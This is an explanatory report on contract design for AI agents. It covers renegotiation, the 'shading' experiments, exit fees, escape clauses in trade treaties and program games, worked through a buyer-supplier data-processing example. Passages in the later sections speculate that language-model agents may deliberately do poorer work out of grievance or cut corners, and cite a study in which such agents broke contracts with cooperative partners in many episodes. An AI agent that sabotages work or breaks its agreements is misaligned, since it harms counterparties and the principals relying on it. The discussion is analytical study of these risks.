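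Control can also move from one side to the other. Hart cites a study by Kaplan and Strömberg of contracts between start-up companies and venture capitalists, in which the venture capitalists often gain control of the board if earnings or net worth fall below a set level. This works well for unforeseen events because the contract needs only a number that a court can check, whatever caused the trouble. But most kinds of trouble must affect that number. The data-processing job has no obvious number of this kind, since the useless output would still pass every technical test.

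### Designing the default and the bargaining power

Hart and Moore showed in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988) how renegotiation can discourage investment when a court can verify very little. As Kultti describes it, a buyer and a seller make investments that they can both see but can't prove in court. The court can tell whether they traded, but if they didn't, it can't tell who refused. Either side can therefore block a trade it dislikes, and the two then change the price just enough for that side to agree.

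Suppose the price is 90 and the supplier's cost turns out to be 95. The buyer raises the price to 95. If the supplier had invested to cut its cost to 92, the buyer would have raised the price only to 92 and kept the saving. The supplier can foresee this, so it invests too little.

Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995) found that the problem is much easier to solve if the court can also verify whether the seller delivered. The contract can then let the seller choose between delivering for one payment and not delivering for another. With suitable payments, the parties invest efficiently even though they can renegotiate, because the buyer can no longer force the price down by refusing to trade. But such an option would not have protected the buyer from the event in the data-processing job, because the supplier could deliver the useless output and claim its 90, which puts the buyer back at −90.

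A contract can also control how the parties bargain. *Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey, 1994) showed that efficient investment and risk-sharing are typically possible if the contract fixes the default and gives one party all the bargaining power. That party keeps everything above the other's default payoff, so it gets the full benefit of its own investment. The other party gets only its default payoff, so the default has to reward its investment by the right amount.

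*Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information* derives both features from fairly ordinary clauses. A specific-performance clause, which entitles a party to the agreed performance and not just to damages, can set the default. A penalty for delay can shift the bargaining power because it makes holding out expensive for the side that pays it. A deposit refunded without interest has the same effect.

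In the data-processing job, the two tools give six possible results after the event:

| If talks fail | Bargaining power | Price of variant | Buyer's gain | Supplier's gain after its 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old contract binds | Equal | 140 | −40 | 55 |
| Old contract binds | All with buyer | 90 | 10 | 5 |
| Old contract binds | All with supplier | 190 | −90 | 105 |
| Either side may cancel free | Equal | 80 | 20 | −5 |
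| Either side may cancel free | All with buyer | 60 | 40 | −25 |
| Either side may cancel free | All with supplier | 100 | 0 | 15 |

If the old contract binds and the buyer has all the bargaining power, the agents get the 10 and 5 they originally expected. The old contract guarantees the supplier 30, and the buyer can make a final offer of 90 for the variant, which gives the supplier the same 30. If the variant had been worth only 80, the buyer would have lost 10 because of the event itself, not a hold-up. The contract does not have to describe the event or the variant. An exit fee can also fix the problem in this example, by changing the default instead of the bargaining power.

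It is hard to prevent further bargaining after the final offer. Two AI agents may settle within seconds, and leaving a deposit without interest for that long costs almost nothing, so the contract would need an explicit penalty for delay. A program that accepts only one offer from the buyer might work better. Even then, the supplier's principal could refuse the offer and contact the buyer's principal directly.

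Strong defaults can also encourage too much investment. Edlin and Reichelstein (1996), in *Holdups and Breach Remedies*, noted that researchers who studied hold-up expected parties to invest too little, while Steven Shavell and William Rogerson, who studied legal remedies for breach of contract, expected them to invest too much. Shavell and Rogerson reasoned that the remedies protect an investment even when the trade it was meant for is no longer worth making.

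Both predictions can be right about the same job. Suppose the agents know that the old output has a 30% chance of becoming useless. The supplier could spend money to cut the cost of the old output from 60 to 50, without affecting the variant. The saving of 10 matters only if the old output is still wanted, so it is worth 7 on average. Under free cancellation the supplier gets half of that, or 3.5, and may pass up a worthwhile improvement. If the contract binds, the supplier gets the whole 10 when the old output is wanted. When it isn't, the supplier still gains 5, because being able to deliver the useless output more cheaply gives it a stronger position when the agents renegotiate. Its average gain is 8.5, so it would be willing to spend 8 on an improvement worth only 7.

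Edlin and Reichelstein showed that a contract for a fixed quantity, which the parties are free to renegotiate, can balance these effects when one side invests. If the contract covers a fraction x of the job and leaves the rest to bargaining, the supplier's average benefit from the saving is

3.5 + 5x

This equals the true value of 7 when x is 0.7, which is also the probability that the buyer will want the output. The agents could therefore fix the right quantity for a risk they know about, but not for an event that neither had thought of, because they would have no probability to put in.

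A different problem arises when an investment benefits the other side. Suppose the supplier could spend 8 on studying the buyer's data, which would raise the output's value to the buyer from 100 to 112 and leave the supplier's own cost unchanged. Without a contract, the supplier would get half of the extra 12, or 6, through bargaining. With a binding contract at 90, it would get none, because the buyer is already entitled to the output at that price. The supplier would not spend the 8 in either case, but the contract weakens its incentive to do so.

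Che and Hausch (1999) proved more generally that if investments benefit the other side enough and the parties can't rule out renegotiation, no contract does better than having none. This is a serious limit for AI agents, because much of the preparation one agent does for another, such as learning its formats and preferences, benefits the other directly.

However, the result depends on how the parties bargain. In *Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments*, Evans (2002) studied a general model that covers both Che and Hausch's setting and Segal's. In his contract, one party has the authority to set the terms of trade, and the other has a non-expiring option to trade on those terms. If the parties can keep bargaining without a deadline, an efficient equilibrium generally exists. The contract does not seem to need a list of possible events, because the party with authority can set the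 terms after the unforeseen event occurs. But two agents may not find the efficient equilibrium, particularly if different firms built them.

### Rigid and flexible contracts in the laboratory

In all these models, the supplier does the job properly once the agents have agreed on a price. Hart and Moore dropped this assumption in a 2008 theory. They proposed that a contract shapes what each side feels entitled to, and that a party that gets less will "shade", or deliberately do a poorer job in ways a court cannot punish. A flexible contract allows many outcomes, so a party may be disappointed by the one it gets. A rigid contract avoids this, but the parties cannot adapt it.

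Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested the theory on students in Zurich, with 68 buyers and 68 sellers in the main experiment. Each unit was worth 140 to the buyer at normal quality and 100 at low quality. A normal-quality unit cost the seller 20 with 80% probability and 80 otherwise. Low quality cost the seller 5 more, so a purely selfish seller would never choose it. Anyone who failed to trade received 10.

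Buyers chose the type of contract before anyone knew the cost. A rigid contract had a single price, while a flexible contract had a range of prices up to 140, and the buyer chose one once the cost was known. Two sellers then competed in an auction that set the fixed price or the bottom of the range. The offer started at 35 and rose until one of them accepted. Competition always kept the fixed price below the high cost, so the parties to a rigid contract could not trade when the cost was high.

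| | Rigid contract | Flexible contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average price when cost was low | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Shading when cost was low | 6% | 25% |
| Shading when cost was high | no trade | 30% |
| Buyer's average profit | 77.9 | 68.9 |
| Seller's average profit | 18.1 | 27.2 |

Buyers with flexible contracts could have paid as little as buyers with rigid ones. Most paid more, and they still received worse quality. They had to pay at least 75 to get the quality that buyers with rigid contracts got for about 40. Buyers therefore earned more from rigid contracts, even though these prevented trade a fifth of the time.

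Buyers' and sellers' combined profits were about 96 under either contract, so rigid terms mainly moved money from sellers to buyers. Without shading, flexible contracts would have produced 108 on average and rigid ones 100, so shading eliminated the whole advantage of being able to adapt. Whether rigid contracts earn buyers more also depends on the experiment's parameters, as Fehr and colleagues acknowledge. With the same behavior, flexible contracts would have been better for buyers if the high cost had come up at least about half the time.

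When Fehr and colleagues lowered the maximum price from 140 to 95, the least a buyer could pay if the cost was high, shading in high-cost cases fell from 30% to 5%. A revision clause may therefore cause less resentment if it limits how far the price can move, but the parties have to know roughly what range a surprise would require.

Sellers accepted a low fixed price more readily if they had competed for it. In one version of the experiment, a random device drew prices from the earlier auctions, so sellers faced the same prices without having bid for them. Shading in rigid contracts rose from 6% to 16%. The effect was stronger in *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition*, by Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, where buyers saw the random price before choosing the type of contract. Sellers then shaded in 33% of rigid contracts, compared with 25% of flexible ones when the cost was low, and the advantage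 of rigid terms disappeared. Fehr and colleagues suggest that an auction lets the buyer leave responsibility for a low price to the market, whereas sellers blame a buyer who knowingly locks in a low price that no market has set.

These experiments did not allow the parties to change a rigid contract, as the two agents in the data-processing job want to do. In *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder let the buyer replace any contract after learning the cost. When a buyer kept to a low fixed price, shading stayed at 6%, so sellers did not seem to feel entitled to a raise even though the buyer was now free to give one.

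Sellers' reactions to a change depended on its purpose. When the cost was high, buyers raised the price in 80% of rigid contracts so that both sides could trade, and sellers shaded in 15% of these cases. When the cost was low, a few buyers used their power to cut the agreed price, and sellers shaded in more than half of these cases. Overall, buyers earned 85.4 from rigid contracts they could revise and 80.8 from flexible ones. Fehr and colleagues conclude that writing a simple contract and changing it when necessary is sometimes better than building in flexibility from the start.

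Such a contract would suit unforeseen events well because it doesn't need to list them, but renegotiation was easier in the experiment than it would be in real life. The sellers had no veto, so they couldn't demand 140 for the variant as the supplier in the data-processing job could. The rules also guaranteed them a price that covered their costs. And both sides knew from the start that the cost would be either 20 or 80, so neither faced anything unforeseen.

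Informal promises also helped, but less. Letting buyers make nonbinding announcements of the prices they planned to pay under a flexible contract reduced shading from 23% to 12% when costs were low. Sellers shaded about as rarely when a buyer could announce a price but chose not to. Fehr and colleagues think these sellers took silence as a sign that the price would be low and lowered their expectations.

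### Whether AI agents would shade out of grievance

An AI agent that cares only about its principal's profit would not shade in these experiments. Shading would cost it 5 and the buyer 40, and because everyone traded anonymously, it could not earn a reputation for punishing low prices. If all sellers were like this, flexible contracts would be the better choice, as standard economics predicts.

Language models may not be like this, because they learn from human writing, which contains plenty of resentment of unfair treatment. People punish unfairness at their own expense in many settings. In an experiment that Fehr and colleagues discuss, one player could offer another two points out of ten. When the first player could have offered an equal split instead, the second rejected the offer 44% of the time, which left both with nothing. A model might imitate this, especially if its instructions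 mention fairness or a long relationship.

The behaviour of recent models suggests the opposite. Most of those that Tewolde and colleagues tested almost always defected in games played once, so they seem to follow their payoffs closely. But defecting raises a player's own payoff, and shading in the Zurich experiments did not, so a seller could defect without shading. A more direct test would put language-model agents in the sellers' place, with some prices set by auction and others at random. Even among the students, 27 of the 68 sellers never shaded, so different models, or the same model with different instructions, could well behave differently.

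For now, it seems reasonable to assume neither that agents show a grievance effect nor that they will do good work without one. Fehr and colleagues deliberately made low quality more expensive to provide, so that selfishness could not explain it. But in most real jobs, careless work is cheaper. A selfish agent would then cut corners under either a rigid or a flexible contract, and fair treatment would not stop it. The people behind the agents can also feel aggrieved. A supplier whose agent is bargained down from 90 to 80 may tell it to do the minimum on the rest of the job.

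Agents without grievances would also lose a useful deterrent. In the Zurich experiments, a buyer who cut the price from about 40 to the minimum of 35 saved 5 but had a better than even chance of losing 40 through poor quality, and few buyers tried it. If the supplier's agent never retaliates at a cost to itself, the buyer's agent has no such reason to hold back, and the supplier has to rely on the default terms for protection.

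## Escape clauses that let one party out at a price

Renegotiation gives each side a veto, which let the supplier in the data-processing job charge 140 for a variant worth 100. An escape clause removes that veto. The most familiar kind lists the reasons that allow a party to leave. For example, the two agents might have agreed that the buyer could cancel if its data arrived corrupted or a regulator banned the processing. But they could not have listed the event that actually happened, because neither of them foresaw it.

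A clause can instead set a price for leaving and ask for no reason. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, designed such contracts for automated negotiators. Either agent can leave at any time by paying the other a fee fixed when they signed. Sandholm and Lesser criticized lists of events because the people behind an agent often don't know everything that could happen, and even if they do, the possible combinations can make the list unmanageable. When only one side can observe an event, that side may also lie about it. With a fee, each agent decides for itself whether to leave, and nobody has to verify its reasons. Mitsubishi soon applied the idea to an electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan.

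### Setting the fee

Suppose the data-processing contract lets the buyer cancel by paying the supplier a fee, F. The two agents can still make a new deal afterwards, and if they split the gain of 40 equally, the new price is 80. The buyer gets 20 − F, and the supplier gets 20 + F minus its sunk cost of 25, or F − 5. These payoffs are the same whether the new deal is for the variant after the event or for the old output in ordinary times, since each is then worth 100 and costs 60.

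The contract gives the buyer a gain of 10 in ordinary times. If the fee is below 10, the buyer gains more by inventing an emergency, cancelling, and buying the same output at 80. After the real event, the buyer takes a loss if the fee is above 20. If the fee is above 60, the buyer would rather stay bound and pay 140 for the variant, for an overall loss of 40. Only a fee between 10 and 20 both deters false emergencies and spares the buyer a loss after a real one.

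| Exit fee | Buyer's gain if it cancels | Supplier's gain if buyer cancels | Buyer's choice in ordinary times | Buyer's choice after the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | −5 | Cancel | Cancel |
| 7 | 13 | 2 | Cancel | Cancel |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | Keep the contract (10) | Cancel |
| 30 | −10 | 25 | Keep the contract (10) | Cancel |
| 70 | −50 | 65 | Keep the contract (10) | Stay bound (−40) |

With a fee of 7, the supplier would still take the job, but the buyer would always cancel, so the real price would be 87. With a fee below 5, the supplier would lose money and never invest.

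The range from 10 to 20 assumes the buyer returns to the same supplier after cancelling. Suppose the fee is 15 and a rival with idle capacity offers to do the job for 70. The buyer gains 15 by switching, compared with 10 under the contract, and the supplier loses 10. A fee of 30 would prevent this, because it equals what the supplier would have earned by finishing the job. The buyer would then leave only for a rival that charged less than 60, the supplier's remaining cost. But a fee of 30 would cost the buyer 10 after the event, so the agents have to decide which risk matters more to them.

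The supplier can also exploit the clause. With a fee of 15, it earns 10 if the buyer cancels and comes back, but only 5 if nothing goes wrong, so it would profit from persuading the buyer's agent that the output had become useless. With a fee only slightly above 10, it would have little to gain from this.

### What the agents still have to foresee

The two limits of the range depend on different knowledge:

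lower limit = price − (value + cost) / 2 = 90 − 80 = 10

upper limit = (value of variant − cost of variant) / 2 = 40 / 2 = 20

The agents know every number in the first line when they sign, but they can't know those in the second, because they haven't thought of the variant. If the variant were worth only 80, the two limits would meet at 10. If it were worth 70, any fee high enough to deter false emergencies would leave the buyer with a loss of at least 5. The buyer can always pay the fee and leave, so it never loses more than F. If false emergencies are the main worry, the agents should set the fee just above the lower limit, which they can calculate.

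Some surprises would move the lower limit too. Suppose a new technique cuts the cost of the old output from 60 to 40 without changing its usefulness. A fresh bargain would now set the price at 70, so the buyer would get 30 − F by cancelling. A fee of 15 would no longer stop the buyer from cancelling to take part of the supplier's saving, and the agents would have needed a fee of at least 20. The limits also depend on how the two sides bargain after a cancellation. If the cost were still 60 and the buyer could dictate the new price, it would pay only 60, and the useful range would be from 30 to 40.

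Sandholm and Lesser's agents need similar knowledge. They know the odds of every offer they might receive from a third party, though they do not have to name events. In one example, a contractor wants to pay a contractee to do a task. The contractor's best outside offer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, so it expects to pay 50 elsewhere. The contractee's is between 0 and 110, so it expects to earn 55 elsewhere. No binding price suits both, but they can agree on 52.5 if the contractor can leave by paying 30 and the contractee by paying 20. Each can then take an unusually good outside offer and compensate the other, which lowers the contractor's expected cost to about 46 and raises the contractee's expected income to about 62.

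When both sides can pay to leave, agents sometimes stay when they should leave. After paying its fee of 20, the contractee would be better off with any outside offer above 72.5. But there is a 22.5% chance that the contractor will leave, in which case the contractee would collect 30 instead of paying 20. It therefore leaves only for an offer above 87. Sandholm and Lesser show that exit fees can benefit both sides despite this waiting.

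Being wrong about the odds is more dangerous. In another example, a contractee gives up a secure 55 elsewhere to sign at a price of 60, and then has no fallback. The contractor can leave by paying 10. The contractee thinks the contractor's outside offers range from 50 to 150, so that the contractor would never gain by leaving. They actually range from 0 to 100, so the contractor leaves half the time and the contractee can expect only 35 on average. A supplier that has already spent its 25 is in much the same position if it hasn't thought of every reason its buyer might leave.

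Exit fees that a platform imposes on everyone are likely to suit individual deals badly. In experiments by An and Lesser, agents that negotiated the exit fee together with the price achieved more joint value than agents whose fees were set by an outside rule.

### Why governments pay to break trade rules

In these examples, the agent that leaves pays the fee. International trade agreements are a harder case, because no court can force a government to pay. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) explains why governments might pay anyway.

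In their model, two governments set tariffs every year. They do best together if both keep tariffs low, but in any single year each would do better by raising its own. The size of this temptation, B, varies because a sudden change in prices, technology or politics can make domestic firms push harder for protection. Each government knows how much pressure it faces this year, but not how much the other faces or what will happen in later years.

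Without an escape clause, the governments cooperate only because breaking the agreement once would end it for good. Let P be what a government gets in an average year of cooperation, N what it gets in an average year of high tariffs on both sides, and δ how much next year counts compared with this one. The agreement can withstand every shock only if

largest possible B < δ / (1 − δ) × (P − N)

Suppose cooperation is worth 10 a year more than a tariff war and δ is 0.8. The right-hand side is then 40. If B is usually 5 but rises to 60 in a crisis, the first crisis ends the agreement.

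An escape clause lets a government raise its tariffs for a year if it publicly bears a cost, k, that the two governments negotiated beforehand. The other government doesn't retaliate, partly because it may want to use the clause itself one day. A government therefore cooperates when B is below k and escapes when B is above it. But it will bear the cost only if staying in the agreement is worth that much. Rosendorff and Milner use K for the highest cost it would bear. In the numerical example, K would be around 40, depending on how often both sides escape.

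If the cost were 3, the governments would use the escape clause every year, because even the usual temptation of 5 exceeds it. At 50, a government in a crisis would abandon the agreement instead of paying. At 20, it would cooperate in normal years, escape in a crisis and then return. Rosendorff and Milner show that if the cost is above K, the agreement will eventually collapse unless the governments are very patient, and that two identical governments would negotiate a cost that avoids this.

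A government pays for using an escape clause because paying preserves its place in the agreement, so nobody has to collect the payment. The international institution only has to check that the government has paid and tell the other members.

An escape clause works less well when governments care less about the future. If δ is 0.5, the future of the agreement is worth about 10, so the cost k has to be between 5 and roughly 10. If δ is 0.2, the future is worth only 2.5, so any cost a government would willingly bear is too small to stop it from escaping in normal years. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, some cost will keep an agreement in force however short-sighted the governments are, but the agreement may do very little.

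Rosendorff and Milner describe the shocks as unanticipated, but they are not strictly unforeseen, because the governments know how likely each level of pressure is and use these odds to choose k. The governments don't need to know what causes the pressure, so the same clause covers an import surge and a change in electoral politics.

Escape clauses may also make agreements easier to reach. The political scientist James Fearon argues that when parties expect a deal to last, they bargain harder over its terms, because they will be bound by them for longer. Rosendorff and Milner reply that the terms matter less if either side can suspend them, and that neither side knows in advance which of them will need to do so.

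The history of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), fits the prediction that governments prefer exits that require them to give up less. Its main escape clause, Article XIX, let a government protect an industry that imports had seriously injured, but the affected exporters could demand compensation or retaliate. Governments used it 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They have used antidumping rules, which allow duties on goods that foreign firms sell at unfairly low prices and require no compensation, more than 2,000 times since 1970. The lack of compensation may not fully explain the difference, since the two procedures call for different evidence, and other researchers think American firms file antidumping complaints because they are more likely to succeed. Rosendorff and Milner answer that these complaints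 succeed more often because the government gives up less by granting them.

An exit fee works only if the party has no cheaper way to leave the contract. If the buyer in the data-processing job can reject the output by claiming a defect that nobody can check, it has no reason to pay 15 to cancel.

Rosendorff and Milner's example of the opposite mistake is the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, which kept members' currencies within agreed bands. As monetary union approached, members found it harder to adjust their rates, and in 1992 Britain and Italy left the mechanism altogether.

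### Telling real emergencies from false ones

*Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) models trade agreements in which only the government itself knows how much political pressure it is under. The governments agree on a maximum tariff for normal times and a higher one for emergencies. If they can claim an emergency without penalty, every government that wants to exceed the lower limit will claim one. The lower limit then restrains nobody, and the governments could have agreed on a single limit instead. Free cancellation has the same effect on the data-processing contract, because the buyer will cancel whenever it wants to, whether or not there is an emergency.

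Bagwell and Staiger examine several ways to deter false claims. One requires a government that claims an emergency to charge exactly the higher tariff. A government under mild pressure does not want a tariff that high, so it has less reason to lie. The data-processing contract could include a similar rule, under which a buyer that cancels may never buy the old output again. This would not hurt the buyer after the real event, when the old output is useless, but would hurt it badly in ordinary times. The agents could write the rule without knowing anything about the event or the variant. However, the buyer could evade it by getting nearly the same output from someone else or under another description.

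Another way is to make the government pay its trading partner compensation that rises with the tariff. Bagwell and Staiger prove that with the right schedule of payments, sufficiently patient governments report their situation honestly and choose the tariffs that are best for both countries together.

A third way is to limit repeated use. Under the WTO's rules, a government that has given an industry emergency protection must then wait as long as that protection lasted before giving it again. Bagwell and Staiger model a simpler version, in which no government may use the clause two periods in a row. Using it now means not having it next time, so governments save it for when the pressure for protection is high. Bagwell and Staiger prove that this beats a single limit if governments are patient enough, all levels of pressure are about equally likely, and the emergency tariff is only slightly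 above the normal one.

How well such a limit protects the supplier depends on how often real emergencies occur. Suppose the same two firms do a series of data-processing jobs, and the buyer may cancel free of charge but not on two jobs in a row. A false emergency gains the buyer 10 now. If a real one then hits the next job, the buyer ends at −40 instead of +20, a loss of 60. A buyer that cares equally about all future jobs will be honest only if the chance of a real emergency is at least one in five per job. (The threshold is higher than one in six because using the clause honestly also means losing it for the next job.) If the chance is 2%, the ban on cancelling again has to last ten jobs.

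Usage limits are a poor safeguard for unforeseen events because they deter false claims only to the extent that the buyer expects to need the clause soon. A buyer that believes it has thought of everything sees no reason to save the clause for later. A fee deters this buyer too, because the buyer has to pay it at once.

Bagwell and Staiger are also uneasy about how the WTO changed the old clause. Its founders dropped the right to compensation or retaliation for the first three years of an emergency measure, to draw governments away from other forms of protection. That removed a penalty that may have deterred governments from invoking the clause dishonestly, though the new limit on repeated use may partly replace it.

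### What treaties contain and how states use it

Treaty specialists distinguish escape clauses, which suspend an obligation for a time, from withdrawal clauses, which end it. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found escape clauses in 19% of a sample of international agreements and withdrawal clauses in 70%. Only 13 agreements, about 6% of the sample, had no escape clause, withdrawal clause or expiry date.

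States do not often use these exits. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, reports 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. Members had withdrawn from only 191 of the treaties. A withdrawal clause typically requires notice, most often of six or twelve months, but no reason or payment.

Notice gives the other parties time to adjust before they lose the treaty's benefits. In the data-processing job, it would help the supplier only if the notice period ended before the supplier had spent its 25. Sandholm and Lesser mention that an exit fee can rise over time, which would suit this job better. The fee could be zero until the supplier invests and 15 afterwards.

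A party can also threaten to withdraw to gain bargaining power, and the right to leave without penalty is most valuable to the party whose departure would hurt the others most. Helfer describes how the United States and the European Communities left the old GATT in the mid-1990s and joined the WTO, which forced developing countries to accept a package of obligations that favoured American and European interests.

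*Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (Kucik and Reinhardt, 2008) provides the better evidence that flexibility helps cooperation. It compares states that had a domestic antidumping system, and so could use the trade regime's main escape route, with states that did not. States with such a system were more likely to join the WTO, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice. Joining the WTO also makes a state more likely to set up an antidumping system, so Kucik and Reinhardt used a statistical model to separate the two effects, and their result depends on that model being right. The result also may not hold for an exit that anyone can buy, since antidumping requires a government to show that foreign firms are dumping goods.

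Governments have not policed abuse as Rosendorff and Milner's theory suggests. In *Making and bending international rules*, Pelc asks how treaties can allow the flexibility they need without inviting abuse. Helfer summarises Pelc's earlier finding that compensation and retaliation under Article XIX declined until they hardly mattered. The trade regime moved instead towards a list of accepted reasons for an exception. A government had to prove that its circumstances qualified, and others could challenge it before the WTO's dispute body, as they did when the United States imposed emergency tariffs on steel in 2002.

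Judges can apply such a list very strictly. Rangel, in *WTO General Exceptions*, counts 48 attempts to use the WTO's general exceptions, which cover aims such as protecting health, and finds that only two succeeded. Rangel works for Public Citizen, an advocacy group critical of these rules, and the low success rate could also mean that governments brought weak cases. But a party that expects to lose almost every time cannot rely on the clause in an emergency.

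Human-rights treaties rely on disclosure. A government can suspend certain rights during a national emergency if it notifies the other members. Helfer discusses two studies of these suspensions. In one, stable democracies with strong courts used this option most often, and they usually said which rights they were suspending and for how long. Governments that voters and courts could not easily hold to account gave less information and kept their suspensions for years. The other study found that autocracies violated more rights during declared emergencies, while democracies did not. Having to give reasons seems to restrain a party mainly when someone at home can punish it for giving bad ones.

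### Exit fees for agents without a reputation

A government that pays to escape a trade rule is protecting decades of future trade, but an AI agent doing one job for a stranger has much less to protect. Suppose the exit fee of 15 falls due only after the supplier has delivered the variant, and nobody enforces it. If the buyer refuses to pay, it saves 15 but loses this supplier's future business, worth about 10 per job, so it should pay only if the chance of a further job after each one is at least 60%. Language-model agents may be no more scrupulous than this buyer. Sajja and colleagues (2026) tested such agents in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* and found that they broke contracts with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of episodes.

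Escrow can take the place of a long relationship. If the buyer has already deposited the price of 90, the escrow program can respond to a cancellation by sending 15 to the supplier and returning 75 to the buyer. Wyse and colleagues used a similar arrangement in their experiments, where the game enforced the agents' contracts at the end. Because the money is already deposited, the agents can base the fee on the job's payoffs without considering how much the buyer values the future. The program only has to check whether the buyer has sent a cancellation message, not whether the output has become useless.

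Limits on repeated use are harder to transfer to AI agents. Other governments know whether France has used an escape clause before, but an AI agent can come back under a new name. The limit would have to apply to the agent's principal, and someone would have to verify the principal's identity.

A principal may also challenge the fee in court. *Designing Electronic Markets for Defeasible-based Contractual Agents* (2013) points out that parties can use legal doctrines to avoid a penalty unless some legal theory justifies it. In the data-processing job, a fee of 15 is easy to defend because the supplier would have earned 30 by finishing the work, but a fee of 70 would be much harder to justify.

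According to the same work, a situation may fall outside the penalty clauses, and the contract then still needs a way to work out a remedy. The buyer's exit fee would not help if the surprise affected the supplier, for instance by making its capacity unusable. The agents could add a fee for the supplier's exit, but to set it they would have to estimate the buyer's loss if the job were never done.

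## Programs that read each other's code and renegotiate

An exit fee releases a party from the old terms, but the two sides must still agree on new ones. If the negotiators are computer programs, their owners can prepare for that renegotiation in the code. In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. Each program is a commitment because it fixes how its owner will respond to whatever the others submit.

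R. Preston McAfee described an early example in 1984. His program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate. If one player submits a program that defects, the code no longer matches, so the other program also defects and the cheat ends up worse off. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) developed the general theory and called a stable pair of programs like this a program equilibrium.

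Requiring an exact code match is brittle because an extra space or a renamed variable would make two such programs defect against each other. Two firms that write their agents separately would almost never produce the same text. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton 2023) cites a critique by Peters and Szentes that such programs cooperate only with the exact partners they were written for. In later designs, a program responds to what the other program does instead of how it is written. For example, it can simulate the other program and copy its move. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so Caspar Oesterheld (2019) had each one cooperate without running a simulation in a small random share of cases, which eventually stops the loop.

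A program can also search for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) discuss one such program, DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof up to some maximum length, cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise, so nobody can exploit it. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the maximum length is large enough, even though each seems to need the other's cooperation before it can prove anything.

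Players can easily see which outcome they should aim for in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in most bargaining. Programs can support almost any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone, and the theory does not determine which one. In the data-processing job, both sides are better off with the variant at either 100 or 140 than with a useless output at 90, and a pair of matching programs could support either price.

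### Two programs with clashing demands

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) uses a small scheduling game to show how this can go wrong. Two principals have AI assistants that must agree on a time to meet. Each principal has a favourite slot, and a third slot is acceptable to both. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting.

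| | Assistant 2: Slot 1 | Assistant 2: Slot 2 | Assistant 2: Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant 1: Slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Assistant 1: Slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Assistant 1: Slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Principal 1 suspects that Principal 2 will submit a guarded program, which chooses Slot 2 unless the other side's code is exactly "always Slot 1", in which case it chooses Slot 1. The best reply to the guarded program is "always Slot 1", which earns 3, but the same reply earns nothing if Principal 2 submits "always Slot 2" instead. Any other reply earns at most 1 in either case. So Principal 1 should submit "always Slot 1" if it thinks the guarded program is more than one-third likely.

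Principal 2 can reason the same way about Slot 2. Both then submit stubborn programs and they never meet. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a subjective equilibrium, meaning each program is the best choice given its owner's beliefs, which may be wrong. Being able to read code does not help here, because each principal must choose its program before seeing the other's.

### What a renegotiation program does

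DiGiovanni and colleagues propose adding a second stage. A renegotiation program contains a default program, which is whatever its owner would have submitted anyway, and a renegotiation function. The function takes any outcome and returns one that is at least as good for both players. In the scheduling game it could turn every missed meeting into a meeting at Slot 3 and leave everything else alone. The program then runs as follows:

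1. It reads the other program and checks whether that is a renegotiation program too.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if the two default programs played each other.
3. It applies both players' renegotiation functions to that outcome and compares the results.
4. If the results agree, it plays its part in the improved outcome.
5. If they differ, it plays its part in the default outcome.
6. If the other program does not renegotiate, it simply runs its own default against that program.

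If the defaults are "always Slot 1" and "always Slot 2", the second step detects that they would lead to a missed meeting. Both functions then return Slot 3, and each principal gets 1 instead of 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues' first proposition is that, for any pair of defaults, if both sides add the same renegotiation function, neither can end up worse off than under the defaults, and sometimes at least one is better off. Adding the function is therefore a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how the parties play that leaves none worse off whatever they would otherwise have done.

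The second proposition shows that a principal never weakens its position by adding a renegotiation function to its default program. If the other side does not renegotiate, the default runs as it would have without the function. If both sides renegotiate but their functions return different results, both play their defaults. If the functions agree, the result is at least as good as the default. A principal that prefers to renegotiate when it expects the same payoff either way will therefore always add the function.

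This argument assumes that the other program does not treat a renegotiation program worse than it would treat the default inside it. As written, the guarded program in the scheduling game breaks this condition, because it gives way only to the exact text "always Slot 1". If Principal 1 puts the same demand inside a renegotiation program, the text no longer matches, so the guarded program picks Slot 2 and Principal 1 gets nothing instead of 3. This penalty is a side effect of matching exact text, a weakness the guarded program shares with McAfee's program. The proposition applies only if principals expect each other's programs to respond to the default inside a renegotiation program.

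### Announcing sets of acceptable outcomes

The two functions also have to return the same result, and the principals may disagree about what it should be, just as they did about the slots. Principal 1 might want to turn a missed meeting into a meeting at Slot 1, and Principal 2 might want Slot 2. Their functions then return different results, and they still miss the meeting. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, who introduced safe Pareto improvements, call this the selection problem.

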